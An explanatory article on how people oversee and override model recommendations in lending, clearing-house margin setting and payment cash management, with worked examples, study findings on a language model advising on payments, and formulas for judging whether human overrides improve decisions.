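# How People Oversee AI Recommendations in High-Stakes Allocation Decisions

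## What does a person overseeing an AI's allocation recommendation do?

The overseer of an AI system's recommendations is the person with the authority to accept, change or reject them, before or after they take effect. Human oversight carries the highest stakes in allocation decisions, which determine who receives a limited resource, or who bears a risk or cost, and how much. Examples include deciding which small firm gets a loan and how much collateral a trading firm must post.

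Research on how people oversee AI recommendations focuses on three questions: how people judge a recommendation when they have their own view, what they add that the model lacks, and whether explanations of why the model made a recommendation help them catch its errors. Most of the evidence comes from lending and laboratory tasks. Much less comes from payment systems or clearing houses (firms that stand between buyers and sellers and cover losses if one side defaults), so conclusions about those are mostly extrapolation.

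### One loan, step by step

Suppose a joinery with six employees applies for an $80,000 loan to buy a machine. A model scores the application and recommends approval, but for only $45,000, at 16% interest over 18 months. The recommendation comes with an explanation that low bank balances in March and April lowered the score more than anything else.

The loan officer reads the recommendation and then forms a view. The firm is nine years old and has repaid two earlier loans, so $45,000 looks low, and the spring dip is odd. The officer looks for facts missing from the file. On a video call, the owner explains that the largest customer, a hotel group, switched in February from paying on delivery to paying after 60 days. The owner sends the new contract and the invoices the hotels have since paid. The officer raises the amount to $65,000 and the term to 24 months, keeps the rate the same, and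 writes down why. If the invoices hadn't matched the owner's explanation, the officer might have accepted the model's figure or refused the loan. The officer would have escalated the file to a senior analyst if the sum had been above the officer's own limit.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese small-business lender whose model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan and at what amount, interest rate and term. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes, makes the final decision and files a report. From 2021 to mid-2023, the lender had let the model decide alone. It brought people back after a regulatory cap on interest rates limited how far the model could offset high risk with high rates, and the model began rejecting too many applicants.

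For the loans those officers approved in 2024, the model had proposed an average of 126,947 yuan at 18.15% over about 17 months, and the officers settled on an average of 161,846 yuan at 14.51% over about 25 months. An override is any final decision that departs from the model's recommendation, so each of those changes is an override, as is the joinery's extra $20,000. Chen and colleagues use the word only for approving a loan that the model would have denied, and 61% of the approved loans met even that narrower definition.

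Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight in general as a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes, and then watches the effect. Passing a case to someone else is one kind of intervention. They also want overseers to document their reasons so that auditors can check them later. They insist that an overseer must be able to recognize a problem and have the power to act on it. An officer who recognized that the spring dip was misleading but had no authority to change the amount would have responsibility without control, which they regard as the most serious way for oversight to fail.

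### Hard and soft information

Most of the joinery's file is hard information, meaning facts recorded as data that a model can use, such as income or repayment history. The reason for the dip is soft information, which is hard to record as data. Officers at the Chinese lender included a lot of soft information in their comments. One officer noted that a borrower's son was willing to help pay the interest. Another explained that a client's supply-chain credit did not appear in the online credit report because loan agreement details were missing.

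*Der Human in the Loop bei der automatisierten Kreditvergabe*, a study of bank lending by the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), describes a German case in which parents on parental leave applied for a property loan while their income was temporarily unusual. A bank adviser recalled that a colleague found the case understandable and told him to process it by hand.

The boundary between hard and soft information can move. If the lender starts recording payment terms in customer contracts, the next model can use those terms, which the officer had to ask for. Soft information is also easier to fake, and applicants have an incentive to tell a good story, so the officer in the example asked for the invoices.

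### Right and wrong recommendations

For a plain yes-or-no recommendation there are four possible outcomes. Suppose the model recommends approving a loan:

| | Officer accepts | Officer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **The recommendation is right** | A sound firm gets its loan (appropriate reliance) | A sound firm goes without (underreliance) |
| **The recommendation is wrong** | The lender funds a firm that cannot repay (overreliance) | The lender avoids a bad loan (appropriate reliance) |

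Overreliance is accepting a recommendation that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish reliance, which is something a person does, from trust, which is an attitude. An officer can distrust the model and still accept everything it recommends, for instance because there is no time to do otherwise.

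The table doesn't show why an officer's decision falls in a given cell. Someone who accepts every recommendation from an accurate model will look good most of the time without having judged anything. Experimenters usually address this by asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice, then letting them revise. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. It lets researchers distinguish people who were right from the start from people who were corrected by the advice. Officers at the Chinese lender get the model's report before they meet the applicant, so nobody knows what they would have decided without it. But 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, so the clearer measurements mostly describe people who don't make such decisions for a living.

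An override can replace one wrong loan amount with another. If the joinery can safely borrow up to $55,000, the model's $45,000 is too low, but the officer's $65,000 is too high by the same amount. A later default would not show that the officer lent too much, because a lender charging 16% interest expects some of its loans to fail. Whether overrides help on balance depends on how often overseers fix errors and how often they introduce them.

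Whether an override is right also depends on the institution's goal, and institutions sometimes have two. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) studies caseworkers who assign homeless households either to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. Policy often puts the most vulnerable household first, while evaluations often reward workers for households that stay housed. A caseworker who overrides the default in favor of the household likely to benefit more is therefore correcting an error by the evaluation's standard, even though the policy would count the override as a mistake.

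### How allocation differs from diagnosis

If a lender has a fixed sum to lend this month, an extra $20,000 for the joinery is money that another applicant will not get. The loan officer has the joinery's file open and probably never sees the other applicant's. Radiology is different, because finding a bleed on one patient's scan does not by itself take anything from the next patient.

When a resource is very scarce, the model is used to rank people, and only those near the top are selected. In *The Accuracy Trap*, Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) calculate that when two groups' average scores differ, the ratio between their chances of selection grows roughly as exp(*t* × *ρ* × *Δ*), where *t* is the height of the cutoff, *ρ* is how closely the score tracks the underlying risk, and *Δ* is the gap between the groups' averages. In their simulation, the gap is half a standard deviation. If the score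 tracks risk perfectly and there are places for half of all applicants, their model implies that members of the higher-scoring group are about 1.5 times as likely to get one. With places for fewer than 3%, they are about 3.3 times as likely. At that same level of scarcity, a very noisy score (*ρ* = 0.2) lowers the ratio to about 1.3. The formula doesn't determine whether the disparity is unjust, which depends on what the groups are and whether the resource is a benefit or a burden. But it does show that a modest difference between groups can become a large one at the cutoff, and an overseer who reviews files one at a time is unlikely to notice.

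Overrides can also be limited in number. Pokharel and colleagues model a caseworker who has only so many, because housing places, managers' patience and working hours all run out. In their model, the best policy is to override only when the gain exceeds the value of saving the override for later. For example, a caseworker with one override and two decisions left should use it now only if the gain is at least what the override would be worth, on average, in the last decision. The limit is a modeling assumption, but records from St. Louis are partly consistent with the model. When departures freed places in a service, caseworkers shifted their overrides toward it. Overrides also peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, though the researchers note that staffing and intake schedules could explain these peaks equally well.

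Overseers who are short of time may use the model less or more. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), people working at full capacity can stop responding to recommendations because they can no longer act on them, while other research finds that they rely on recommendations to avoid the effort of thinking a case through.

Errors in allocation also fall on different people. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that in lending, a wrong approval mostly hurts the lender and a wrong refusal mostly hurts the applicant. Only the wrong approval produces a repayment record that reveals the error. D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student consulting on small loans. He could check the model where it would have refused loans the officers had made, because repayment records existed,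 but not where it would have approved applicants the officers had refused, because there was no loan to track.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and the missing portion can be most of the data. *Hidden Tails* (2026) analyzes 2012 records from the online lender LendingClub, which include 53,367 issued loans, of which 8,644 defaulted, and 337,277 rejected applications whose repayment nobody can observe. None of the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660 received a loan. One statistical correction needs a "shadow variable", a recorded fact that predicts repayment but had no separate influence on the decision to lend. Bücker (2026) argues in *The price of a weak shadow variable* that credit data will not contain one if the lender used the same recorded facts to predict repayment, since a lender who does this well will already have used any fact that predicts it.

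The overseer therefore gets lopsided feedback, seeing which approved borrowers default but never learning which rejected applicants would have repaid. Other incentives can outweigh any caution this encourages. The officers at the Chinese lender, for example, had targets for the number of loans they approved.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that doctors have long known this problem as verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test. A hospital could, at a cost, test the remaining patients, because whether they have the disease doesn't depend on what the doctor decides. But a lender can find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid only by making the loan.

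### Approving, monitoring and setting limits

The officer handling the joinery's application decides it personally, but people can also oversee a model without deciding each case. The same lender might let the model approve loans under $20,000 by itself while a risk manager watches approval and default rates and halts the model if they jump. A credit committee might never look at individual cases and instead set the largest sum the model may lend, the lowest score it may accept and the kinds of business it must leave to people.

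The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) list three approaches that roughly match: human-in-the-loop for approving each case, human-on-the-loop for monitoring and stepping in, and human-in-command for authority over the system as a whole. Writers use these labels inconsistently, so it is safer to ask what the person can see and change. For example, *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) defines human-in-command as ultimate authority over a system's objectives, but its example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's safety predictions in a clinical trial, which looks a lot like the loan officer's job.

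What the person does varies a great deal. A risk manager who watches thousands of loans can notice that the model has begun to drift or that one group's approvals have fallen sharply, which no single file would reveal. But the risk manager will never hear about the hotel group's new payment terms, because soft information like this mostly enters the decision when somebody talks to the applicant.

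Banks combine these arrangements. HIIG describes a traffic-light system, which most banks still build on fixed if-then rules rather than models that learn from data. Green leads to approval and red to refusal, and in those clear cases the front-desk staff have no discretion, even though they meet the customer and can see the score. Yellow cases go to risk analysts, who examine the finances and make the final decision. Whoever sets the width of the yellow band thus decides how many applicants get a human judgment. If the joinery's weak spring had pushed its score into the red, the file would normally have stopped at the front desk, and no analyst would have asked about the hotels.

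## How do people overrule models in clearing houses and payment systems?

At a clearing house, a model sets the collateral that each member must post, and people usually step in only when they think the model has gone wrong. Most of these models are statistical formulas applied to past prices, not AI. Staff can trace a collateral requirement back to its inputs, which people overseeing a language model usually can't do with its output. Clearing houses are therefore useful for studying who may overrule a model, how quickly and how openly, but they provide only weak evidence of how people judge AI.

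### From price history to a margin call

If a trading firm defaults, the clearing house has to close out the firm's positions, and prices may move against it before it finishes. Initial margin is the collateral it collects in advance against that loss. (Variation margin, which usually changes hands daily, settles price changes that have already happened.)

According to ISDA, a trade association for derivatives markets, most systemically important clearing houses use some form of filtered historical value-at-risk. Suppose a member holds a portfolio of energy futures that the clearing house assumes would take two days to close out. The model takes, say, 1,000 past two-day price moves and rescales each one to match current market volatility. It calculates what today's portfolio would have gained or lost in each case and sets the margin near the tenth-largest loss, say $40 million. That margin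 would have covered 99% of the cases, the usual international minimum.

The clearing house then adds charges for other risks, such as the risk that a position is too large to sell quickly. CCP Global's *CPMI-IOSCO Consultation on Updated Guidance and Public Disclosures* (2026), a response from the clearing houses' association, describes these add-ons as a supplement for risks that price histories do not readily show.

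Because the model rescales for current volatility, margin rises when markets are turbulent, which is also when cash is hardest to find. BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO's *Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin in centrally cleared markets* (2025), a report by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and two other global standard-setters, measured this increase in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. Total initial margin rose by about $300 billion, or 40%, between the end of February and mid-March 2020. At clearing houses for ordinary shares, it more than quadrupled. Add-ons accounted for about a tenth of the overall increase, and the core models for the rest.

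A clearing house can reduce these jumps by requiring more margin in calm periods, but then members pay for the extra collateral every day. It can also let margin lag behind the market, but that leaves it less protected. The Bank of England's *Draft supervisory statement on CCP margin* calls this a "trilemma" between covering the risk, keeping the average cost down and keeping margin from reacting too sharply.

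### From a failed backtest to an override

Staff check the model by backtesting, which means comparing the margin it set with the losses that followed. A model meant to cover losses on 99% of days should fall short on two or three days out of 250. If it fell short on seven, and the shortfalls were independent, staff would have good reason to think it was setting margin too low, because a sound model would fall short on seven or more days in only a little more than 1% of 250-day periods.

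According to BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO, staff then generally take the concern to the chief risk officer, the risk committee, the board or a similar senior body, which decides whether to adjust the model's output. Only a few clearing houses have a specific trigger for an override. The rest rely on expert judgment, reasoning that the circumstances are exceptional and can't be defined in advance. After the decision, the clearing house contacts the affected members, often also issues a notice, and occasionally puts out a press release.

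The adjustment often changes a setting inside the model. Regulators saw clearing houses do this in March 2020 and again in 2022, when commodity markets became volatile after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The settings included:

- the confidence level, which is 99% in the example;
- the margin period of risk, meaning the time the clearing house assumes it needs to close out a position;
- the volatility floor, which is the lowest volatility the model may assume;
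- the scan range, which is the range of price moves that some older models test a portfolio against.

Small changes to these settings can change the margin by millions of dollars. If price moves followed a bell curve and were independent from day to day, raising the confidence level from 99% to 99.5% would increase the $40 million margin to about $44 million. Keeping the level at 99% but allowing three days for the close-out instead of two would increase it to about $49 million. A change to a setting can also affect every firm that holds the product, whereas the loan officer's extra $20,000 for the joinery changed one loan.

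Clearing houses sometimes override their margin models even when no backtest has failed. Some raise margin before an election or referendum so that members face a smaller increase if the result makes the market volatile. Others hold margin below the model's figure to limit how much and how fast it rises.

Clearing houses have one advantage over lenders in judging these adjustments afterwards. A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, but prices keep moving whatever margin the clearing house charged, so staff can compare the actual price moves with both the model's figure and the adjusted one. They can't observe whether a lower margin call kept a member from defaulting, or whether a higher one would have forced members to sell into a falling market.

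### How common overrides are

BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO surveyed 28 clearing houses from around the world, covering all the major asset classes. About 12 (42%) had overridden their margin model since 2020, and the number of days on which they had done so varied widely. About 19 (68%) had a process for deciding when to override, and about six of those (32%) said they had published it.

The survey counts overrides but does not measure whether the adjusted margins covered losses better than the model's would have, or whether they cost members less. According to the report, clearing houses and regulators don't always review overrides afterwards. In some cases, which the report calls relatively rare, market participants got no warning and hardly any explanation.

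The number of overrides also depends on what people call an override. *A balanced approach to central counterparty margining*, a paper in the *Journal of Financial Market Infrastructures*, compares fully automated margin models with one where staff review the output of a value-at-risk model before they settle the final parameters. Because human judgment is a routine step in the second approach, a clearing house that uses it might report few overrides, or none, even though its staff often change the model's output.

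### The waiver of January 2021

A well-documented case from the US stock market shows how much money can depend on a single discretionary decision. Under its rules, the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), which clears US stock trades, could charge an "excess capital premium" to members whose margin requirement exceeded their spare capital. This premium was added to the margin requirement and equaled the gap between the two figures multiplied by the ratio of the requirement to the spare capital. A broker with $500 million of spare capital and a $1 billion requirement would owe a $1 billion premium. If its requirement rose to $1.5 billion, the premium would triple to $3 billion.

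In late January 2021, heavy buying by small investors caused wild swings in the prices of GameStop and a few other stocks. Many of these investors used the broker Robinhood, whose chief executive, Vlad Tenev, described the morning of January 28 in written testimony to the House Financial Services Committee. At about 5:11 a.m., Robinhood received an automated notice from the clearing house, NSCC, that its deposit was about $3 billion short. The required deposit included a premium of more than $2.2 billion. Robinhood decided to stop its customers from buying the most volatile stocks and informed NSCC. NSCC first cut the premium by more than half and then, shortly after 9 a.m., waived it entirely, which left a total requirement of about $1.4 billion. Robinhood already had $696 million on deposit and paid in about $737 million more.

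Other firms also received waivers that day, and the committee's staff reported in *Game Stopped* (2022) that the total came to $9.7 billion. NSCC's rules allowed it to waive the charge, but the staff found that its parent company had no detailed written procedures for deciding when to do so and had regularly waived such charges over the previous two years.

The argument for the waiver is that the formula's charge could have pushed a large broker into default when the market was already under strain. Robinhood had also just reduced its risk by restricting trading, which the overnight calculation could not have taken into account. But the premium was meant to discourage members from taking on more risk than their capital could support, and it does little to discourage them if the clearing house regularly waives it. Robinhood's survival that day doesn't show that the waiver was right, because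 margin is meant to cover losses when a member defaults.

### Should experts be able to overrule the model?

Clearing houses told BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO that they use discretion to make sure margin covers the risk, keep it stable, match it to how easily members could trade out of their positions, anticipate events that haven't moved prices yet, and take account of feedback from users. Anticipating events is probably the strongest reason, because the risk committee knows that a referendum is due on Thursday, information that a model that learns from past prices lacks. *A balanced approach to central counterparty margining* concludes that data-driven models combined with expert judgment capture the risks best.

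Even with newer margin models, someone still has to notice when a model sets margin too low and ask for more. Clancy (2026), in *Clearing banks pick holes in VAR-based CCP margin models*, reports that banks find value-at-risk models less prone to sudden jumps than older models, but also less predictable and prone to setting margin too low.

The main argument against discretion is that members can't prepare for it. A firm can estimate how much cash it would need in a crisis by running its portfolio through the clearing house's margin simulator, but the simulator reproduces only the model, not a risk committee's decisions. Margin calls are hard to forecast even without overrides. Fewer than half of the banks and brokers that BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO surveyed said they had the data and tools to estimate a clearing house's margin calls in advance. ISDA adds that many models respond to the path prices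 take as well as to the total move. Replaying a crisis day by day can produce a margin increase two to three times as large as entering the same move in one step.

A few clearing houses reversed this argument. They worried that simulators would limit their ability to respond in a crisis, because members would come to expect the simulated figure. Some also feared that if they disclosed too much about their models, members would arrange their portfolios to look safer than they were. These worries are reasonable, but a clearing house that would rather not explain itself could also use them as an excuse.

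Pressure from members is harder to identify. Members must fund the margin, and clearing houses consult them, for example through the risk committee. "Feedback from users" can therefore mean that a member has pointed out a real problem, such as a market too thin to absorb forced sales, or that a member wants to post less collateral. BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO don't report how often such pressure changes a decision. They do note a similar effect between clearing members and their own clients, whose extra charges members sometimes drop to compete for business.

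The international principles for clearing houses give a partial answer because they prioritize covering potential losses over avoiding abrupt increases in margin. An override that lowers margin during a crisis therefore needs a stronger justification than one that raises it. Members are also most likely to ask for overrides that lower margin.

### Proposal 8 and what has happened since

BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO call discretion "valuable and necessary" and propose to keep it, with more rules around it. Under the eighth of their ten proposals, a clearing house would write down the situations in which an override may be warranted, who may make one, and how far it may go before it counts as a material change to the model. It would keep monitoring the setting or output it had overridden, and review each use of discretion afterwards. It would also owe information to several groups:

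| Who | What the clearing house would provide |
|---|---|
| Market participants | A chance to comment on the procedures and on the results of reviews, for example through the risk committee |
| The public | The situations in which discretion may apply, and how the clearing house governs its use |
| Supervisors | The full procedures, plus the total size and duration of overrides compared with the unadjusted margin, with reasons |
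| Members affected by an override | An explanation of the reasons |

If these rules had applied in January 2021, NSCC's parent would have needed the written procedures that the committee's staff couldn't find, but the rules would not have determined whether to waive the charge.

On May 6, 2026, CPMI-IOSCO (2026), two of the three bodies behind the report, opened a consultation on adding the proposal to their guidance for clearing houses. They say the additions would not create new standards, because the guidance would describe acceptable ways to meet the existing principles and a clearing house could choose another way. Regulation Tomorrow's *CPMI IOSCO consult on updated guidance and public disclosures* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the draft defines margin overrides as discretionary, temporary deviations from the model's estimate, in either direction. The draft would make the clearing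 house's board ultimately responsible for the framework that governs overrides.

The consultation closed on June 30, and no final version appears to have come out by early December 2026. ISDA points out that the draft omits the part of proposal 8 about sharing information with the authorities. This gap is significant because only supervisors were due to receive figures on the size and duration of overrides. FIA (2026), the trade association for futures and cleared swaps, wants clearing houses to include those figures in their regular public disclosures. CCP Global asked for flexibility in general, and some of its members strongly opposed a new measure of how sharply margin responds to markets, but it did not specifically object to the override rules in its letter.

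Even the figures FIA wants would show only how far people had departed from the model and for how long. Someone would have to compare backtests of the adjusted margin and the model's margin to learn whether those departures were right. Clearing houses have the data for this comparison, and the reviews in proposal 8 would be a natural place for it, but the proposal doesn't specifically include it.

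### Testing a language model as a cash manager

Research on payment systems has come closer to modern AI. In a real-time gross settlement system, such as Fedwire in the United States or Lynx in Canada, banks settle large payments individually and immediately. To make a payment, a bank needs money in its account at the central bank. It can get that money by pledging collateral, which is costly, or wait and use the money other banks pay it. The bank's cash manager decides how much liquidity to secure in the morning and which payments to release during the day. Rule-based software already handles many of the small, non-urgent payments.

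In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (2025), Aldasoro of the Bank for International Settlements and Desai of the Bank of Canada tested whether a general-purpose language model could advise on these decisions. They used OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model since replaced by newer ones, with no special training. They described a situation in a short prompt, asked what the model would do, and repeated each of the three main scenarios ten times in fresh sessions.

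In the simplest scenario, the bank has $10 and two $1 payments waiting, and an urgent $10 payment might arrive in the next period. In all ten runs, the model recommended delaying both small payments to keep the full $10 available. Aldasoro and Desai then varied the chance of the urgent payment. The model still recommended delaying both small payments in all ten runs when the chance was 0.5%, and in seven of ten when it was 0.1%.

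Aldasoro and Desai interpret this as a stable precautionary motive. But advice can be consistent and still wrong, and the prompt gave no costs for delay. Holding the small payments makes sense only if *p* × *D* is greater than *d*, where *p* is the chance of the urgent payment, *D* is the cost of delaying it, and *d* is the cost of delaying the two small ones. Delaying the urgent payment would have to be more than 200 times as costly as delaying the small ones if *p* is 0.5%, and more than 1,000 times as costly if *p* is 0.1%. That might be true of a payment that keeps another institution from defaulting, but a cash manager would want to know whether it is before accepting the advice.

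The next scenario adds incoming money. The bank has $10, with a $1 payment and a $2 payment waiting. It has a 90% chance of receiving $2 in the first period and a 50% chance of having to make an urgent $10 payment in the second. In nine out of ten runs, the model recommended sending the $1 payment and holding the $2 payment until the incoming money arrived. In the other run, it recommended holding both.

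Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that this is not fully optimal, and simple arithmetic shows why. Sending $1 leaves the bank with $9, so it can't cover the urgent payment if that payment comes up and the incoming $2 doesn't arrive. If these two events are independent, the chance of both is 50% × 10%, or 5%. Sending the $2 payment instead would settle twice as much with the same 5% chance of a shortfall, though the shortfall would be $2 rather than $1. If the bank can wait for the incoming $2 before sending anything, it can then send the $2 payment and still have the $10 it needs for the urgent one.

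The hardest scenario covers three periods and asks how much liquidity to secure at the start, at a cost of 1.5%:

- In the first period, the bank has a $5 payment to make and a 99% chance of receiving $5.
- In the second, it has a 90% chance of having to make an urgent $10 payment and again a 99% chance of receiving $5.
- In the third, it must settle whatever is left, borrowing at a higher rate if necessary.

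The model recommended $5 in eight of ten runs and a larger amount in the others. Five dollars is sensible because it covers everything if both incoming payments arrive, and starting with $10 would double the upfront cost to guard against an unlikely shortfall.

The model's reasoning was less sound than its answer. It put the chance of having to borrow after both incoming payments failed at 0.00045, or 0.045%, but the scenario's numbers give 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.009%. More importantly, the bank would also be $5 short if only one of the two payments failed and the urgent payment came due. The chance that at least one fails and the urgent payment comes due is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 1.8%, which is about 40 times the model's figure. Correcting the error doesn't change the recommendation, but a cash manager who relied on the stated risk would have badly underestimated how often the bank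 would need to borrow.

### Where a person would review the advice

Aldasoro and Desai describe five levels of AI autonomy in payment systems. At the second level, which these scenarios represent, the AI recommends an action and a human cash manager carries it out. At the third, the AI carries out predefined tasks by itself. At the fourth, it adapts its strategy within risk limits set by a person, and at the fifth, it runs the whole process with minimal oversight. As autonomy increases, the person's job moves from approving each payment, as a loan officer approves each loan, to setting limits, as a credit committee does.

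They tried the third level with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5, which could operate a web browser. It opened an online form with multiple-choice questions about payments, answered them all and submitted the form without help. When a question described suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sends between $1 million and $5 million, the model tended to ask for human intervention. This is encouraging, but the questions listed the options (process, defer, verify or flag), so the model only had to recognize that caution was the right one. In live operation it would have to notice the odd transfer among thousands of ordinary ones without being asked.

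The study tested no human overseers, so it doesn't show whether a cash manager would have caught the weak answer in the second scenario or the wrong probability in the third, or would have approved both because the advice sounded competent. A manager would have only moments for each payment, and the explanation containing the wrong probability was fluent and reached a sensible conclusion.

That manager would not be able to see some problems. Aldasoro and Desai looked at a single bank weighing its own costs, but when one bank delays a payment, another bank has to wait for its money. If every bank used a similar model, and every model recommended holding payments back until money came in, the incoming payments that each bank was counting on would stop arriving. Each cash manager would see a recommendation that looked prudent and have no obvious reason to override it. The central bank or other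 operator that runs the system would be better placed to see the queues building up across banks.

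## How can we tell whether oversight improves decisions?

A cash manager who reviews an AI's advice may catch a mistake, but may also reject correct advice. If the model is accurate, rejecting correct advice even occasionally can cancel out all the benefit of catching mistakes.

### When overrides raise accuracy

Suppose a model recommends approving or refusing each of 1,000 loan applications and is right about 900 of them. The officers who review its recommendations correct 40% of the wrong ones and wrongly change 5% of the right ones. They fix 40 errors (40% of 100) and introduce 45 (5% of 900), so 895 decisions end up right. The lender would have made five more correct decisions by following every recommendation, even though its officers are eight times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one.

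In general, let *p* be the probability that the model is right, *c* the correction rate (the share of wrong recommendations that overseers put right) and *f* the false override rate (the share of right recommendations that they wrongly change). The share of right decisions after review is *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*. This is higher than *p* only when

(1 − *p*)*c* > *pf*

The left side is the share of all cases in which overseers fix an error, and the right side is the share in which they introduce one. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) proves that a person improves on the model's accuracy only if correct overrides outnumber wrong ones, which is the same condition stated in counts. In the example, only 40 of the 85 overrides were correct.

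The condition gets harder to meet as the model improves. If the model is right 99% of the time, it makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, and officers with the same correction rate fix four of them. To do better than the model, they must wrongly override fewer than four of the 990 correct recommendations, a false override rate below about 0.4%. Schoeffer and colleagues also show that when a model is 90% accurate, a person who rejects more than 20% of its recommendations will do worse than the model, even if those rejections include every error.

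In a small sample, human overrides can improve on a model's accuracy by chance. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if a model gets seven of ten cases right and someone overrides three of the ten at random, there is an 18.3% chance that the final decisions are more accurate than the model's. A lender that tested human review on only a few files could easily conclude that its reviewers had good judgment when they had just been lucky.

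### Unequal costs and fixed budgets

Counting right decisions treats all errors as equally bad. To account for differences in harm, let *p* be the share of AI recommendations that are right, *c* the share of wrong recommendations that overseers fix, and *f* the share of right recommendations that they replace with wrong decisions. If *G* is the average harm avoided by fixing an error and *L* is the average harm caused by introducing one, oversight reduces total harm when (1 − *p*)*cG* > *pfL*.

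Suppose a bad loan costs the lender $20,000 and refusing a sound firm costs it $3,000 in lost profit. If all 40 errors that the officers fixed were bad loans, and all 45 that they introduced were refusals of sound firms, they saved the lender $800,000 and lost it $135,000. The lender is $665,000 better off despite the lower accuracy. But if the 40 errors they fixed were refusals of sound firms and the 45 they introduced were bad loans, the lender is $780,000 worse off with the same accuracy. The $3,000 also leaves out what a wrong refusal costs the firm, and someone who counted that might reject the first set of overrides too.

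A fixed budget complicates the count further, because approving one applicant means refusing another. Suppose officers fund ten sound firms that the model ranked below the cutoff. To make room, the lender drops ten other firms from the approved pile without reviewing them. If 90% of the firms in that pile would have repaid, nine sound firms lose their loans, so the ten correct overrides add a net total of only one sound loan. A review of only the ten files that officers approved would find no mistakes. The lender could lose fewer sound loans by dropping the firms that the model ranked lowest in the approved pile, provided the ranking still predicts repayment that close to the cutoff.

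### Sensitivity and criterion

The correction rate and the false override rate tend to rise together, because an officer who overrides more recommendations catches more errors but also rejects more good recommendations. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, treats an overseer's ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones (sensitivity) as separate from their readiness to override (criterion). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

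Imagine that each recommendation leaves the officer with some amount of doubt. Wrong recommendations cause more doubt on average, but there is overlap, because a sound approval can look odd and a bad one can look fine. The officer overrides whenever the doubt exceeds a certain level, which is the criterion. Sensitivity is the gap between the average doubt that wrong recommendations cause and the average doubt that right ones cause, in standard deviations. If doubt follows a bell curve of the same width in both cases, then

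*d′* (sensitivity) = Z(*c*) − Z(*f*)

*k* (criterion) = −½[Z(*c*) + Z(*f*)]

where Z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. (Textbooks usually write the criterion as *c*, which here stands for the correction rate.) A *d′* of zero means that the overseer can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones at all. A high *k* means that the overseer seldom overrides.

The officers in the example have a *d′* of about 1.39. The table keeps that constant and changes only their readiness to override:

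| Readiness to override | Correction rate | False override rate | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Right decisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17% | 1% | 17 | 9 | 908 |
| Medium | 40% | 5% | 40 | 45 | 895 |
| High | 71% | 20% | 71 | 180 | 791 |

The officers in the bottom row catch the largest share of errors but do the most damage, so that share alone is a misleading measure of oversight. The officers in the top row beat the model, but they are no better than the others at telling its wrong recommendations from its right ones. If the economy turned and the model was right only half the time, they would raise accuracy from 50% to about 58%, and the officers in the middle row would raise it to 67.5%. The best criterion therefore depends on how often the model is wrong and how harmful each error is, but better sensitivity helps in all of these situations.

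Low sensitivity isn't always the overseer's fault. Gaube and colleagues point out that people can miss relevant cues because of lapses in attention or gaps in training, but also because an interface presents the cues badly or gives too little time to read them.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a change of criterion in an experiment where 290 online participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Participants who received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time needed less evidence to say yes than participants with no AI, but accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. The criterion was for identifying themes, not for overriding the AI. Still, a similar change among loan officers could mean more bad loans and fewer wrong refusals, with no change in overall accuracy. Participants who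 knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to their criterion.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a related distinction, using payoffs. They compare people's decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and then with those of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the people did. Suppose an ideal officer could have spotted all 100 of the loan model's errors. An ideal officer limited to 85 overrides, the number in the original example, would have made 985 right decisions, but the real officers made 895. Of the 105 right decisions they missed, 15 are due to overriding too seldom and 90 to overriding in the wrong cases. (A realistic ideal would be lower, because nobody could detect some of the errors from the file.)

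In one experiment with law school admission questions, the original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that participants did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to be more skeptical would have helped little. Another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, gave people almost no chance to improve on the AI, because the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from their judgments.

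### Why trust, agreement and override rates mislead

Managers can easily count how often officers override the model, but they learn little from the count about whether the overrides improve decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a person who accepts seven of ten recommendations from a model that is right about seven. With this 30% override rate, all ten decisions are right if the person overrides the model's three errors, but only four are right if the person overrides three correct recommendations.

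A rise in accuracy can also have very different causes. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two explanations of a model's recommendations that each raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%, still below the model's own 70%. One leads people to accept fewer recommendations but choose much better which ones to accept, while the other leads them to accept 90% of recommendations and be wrong every time they override one.

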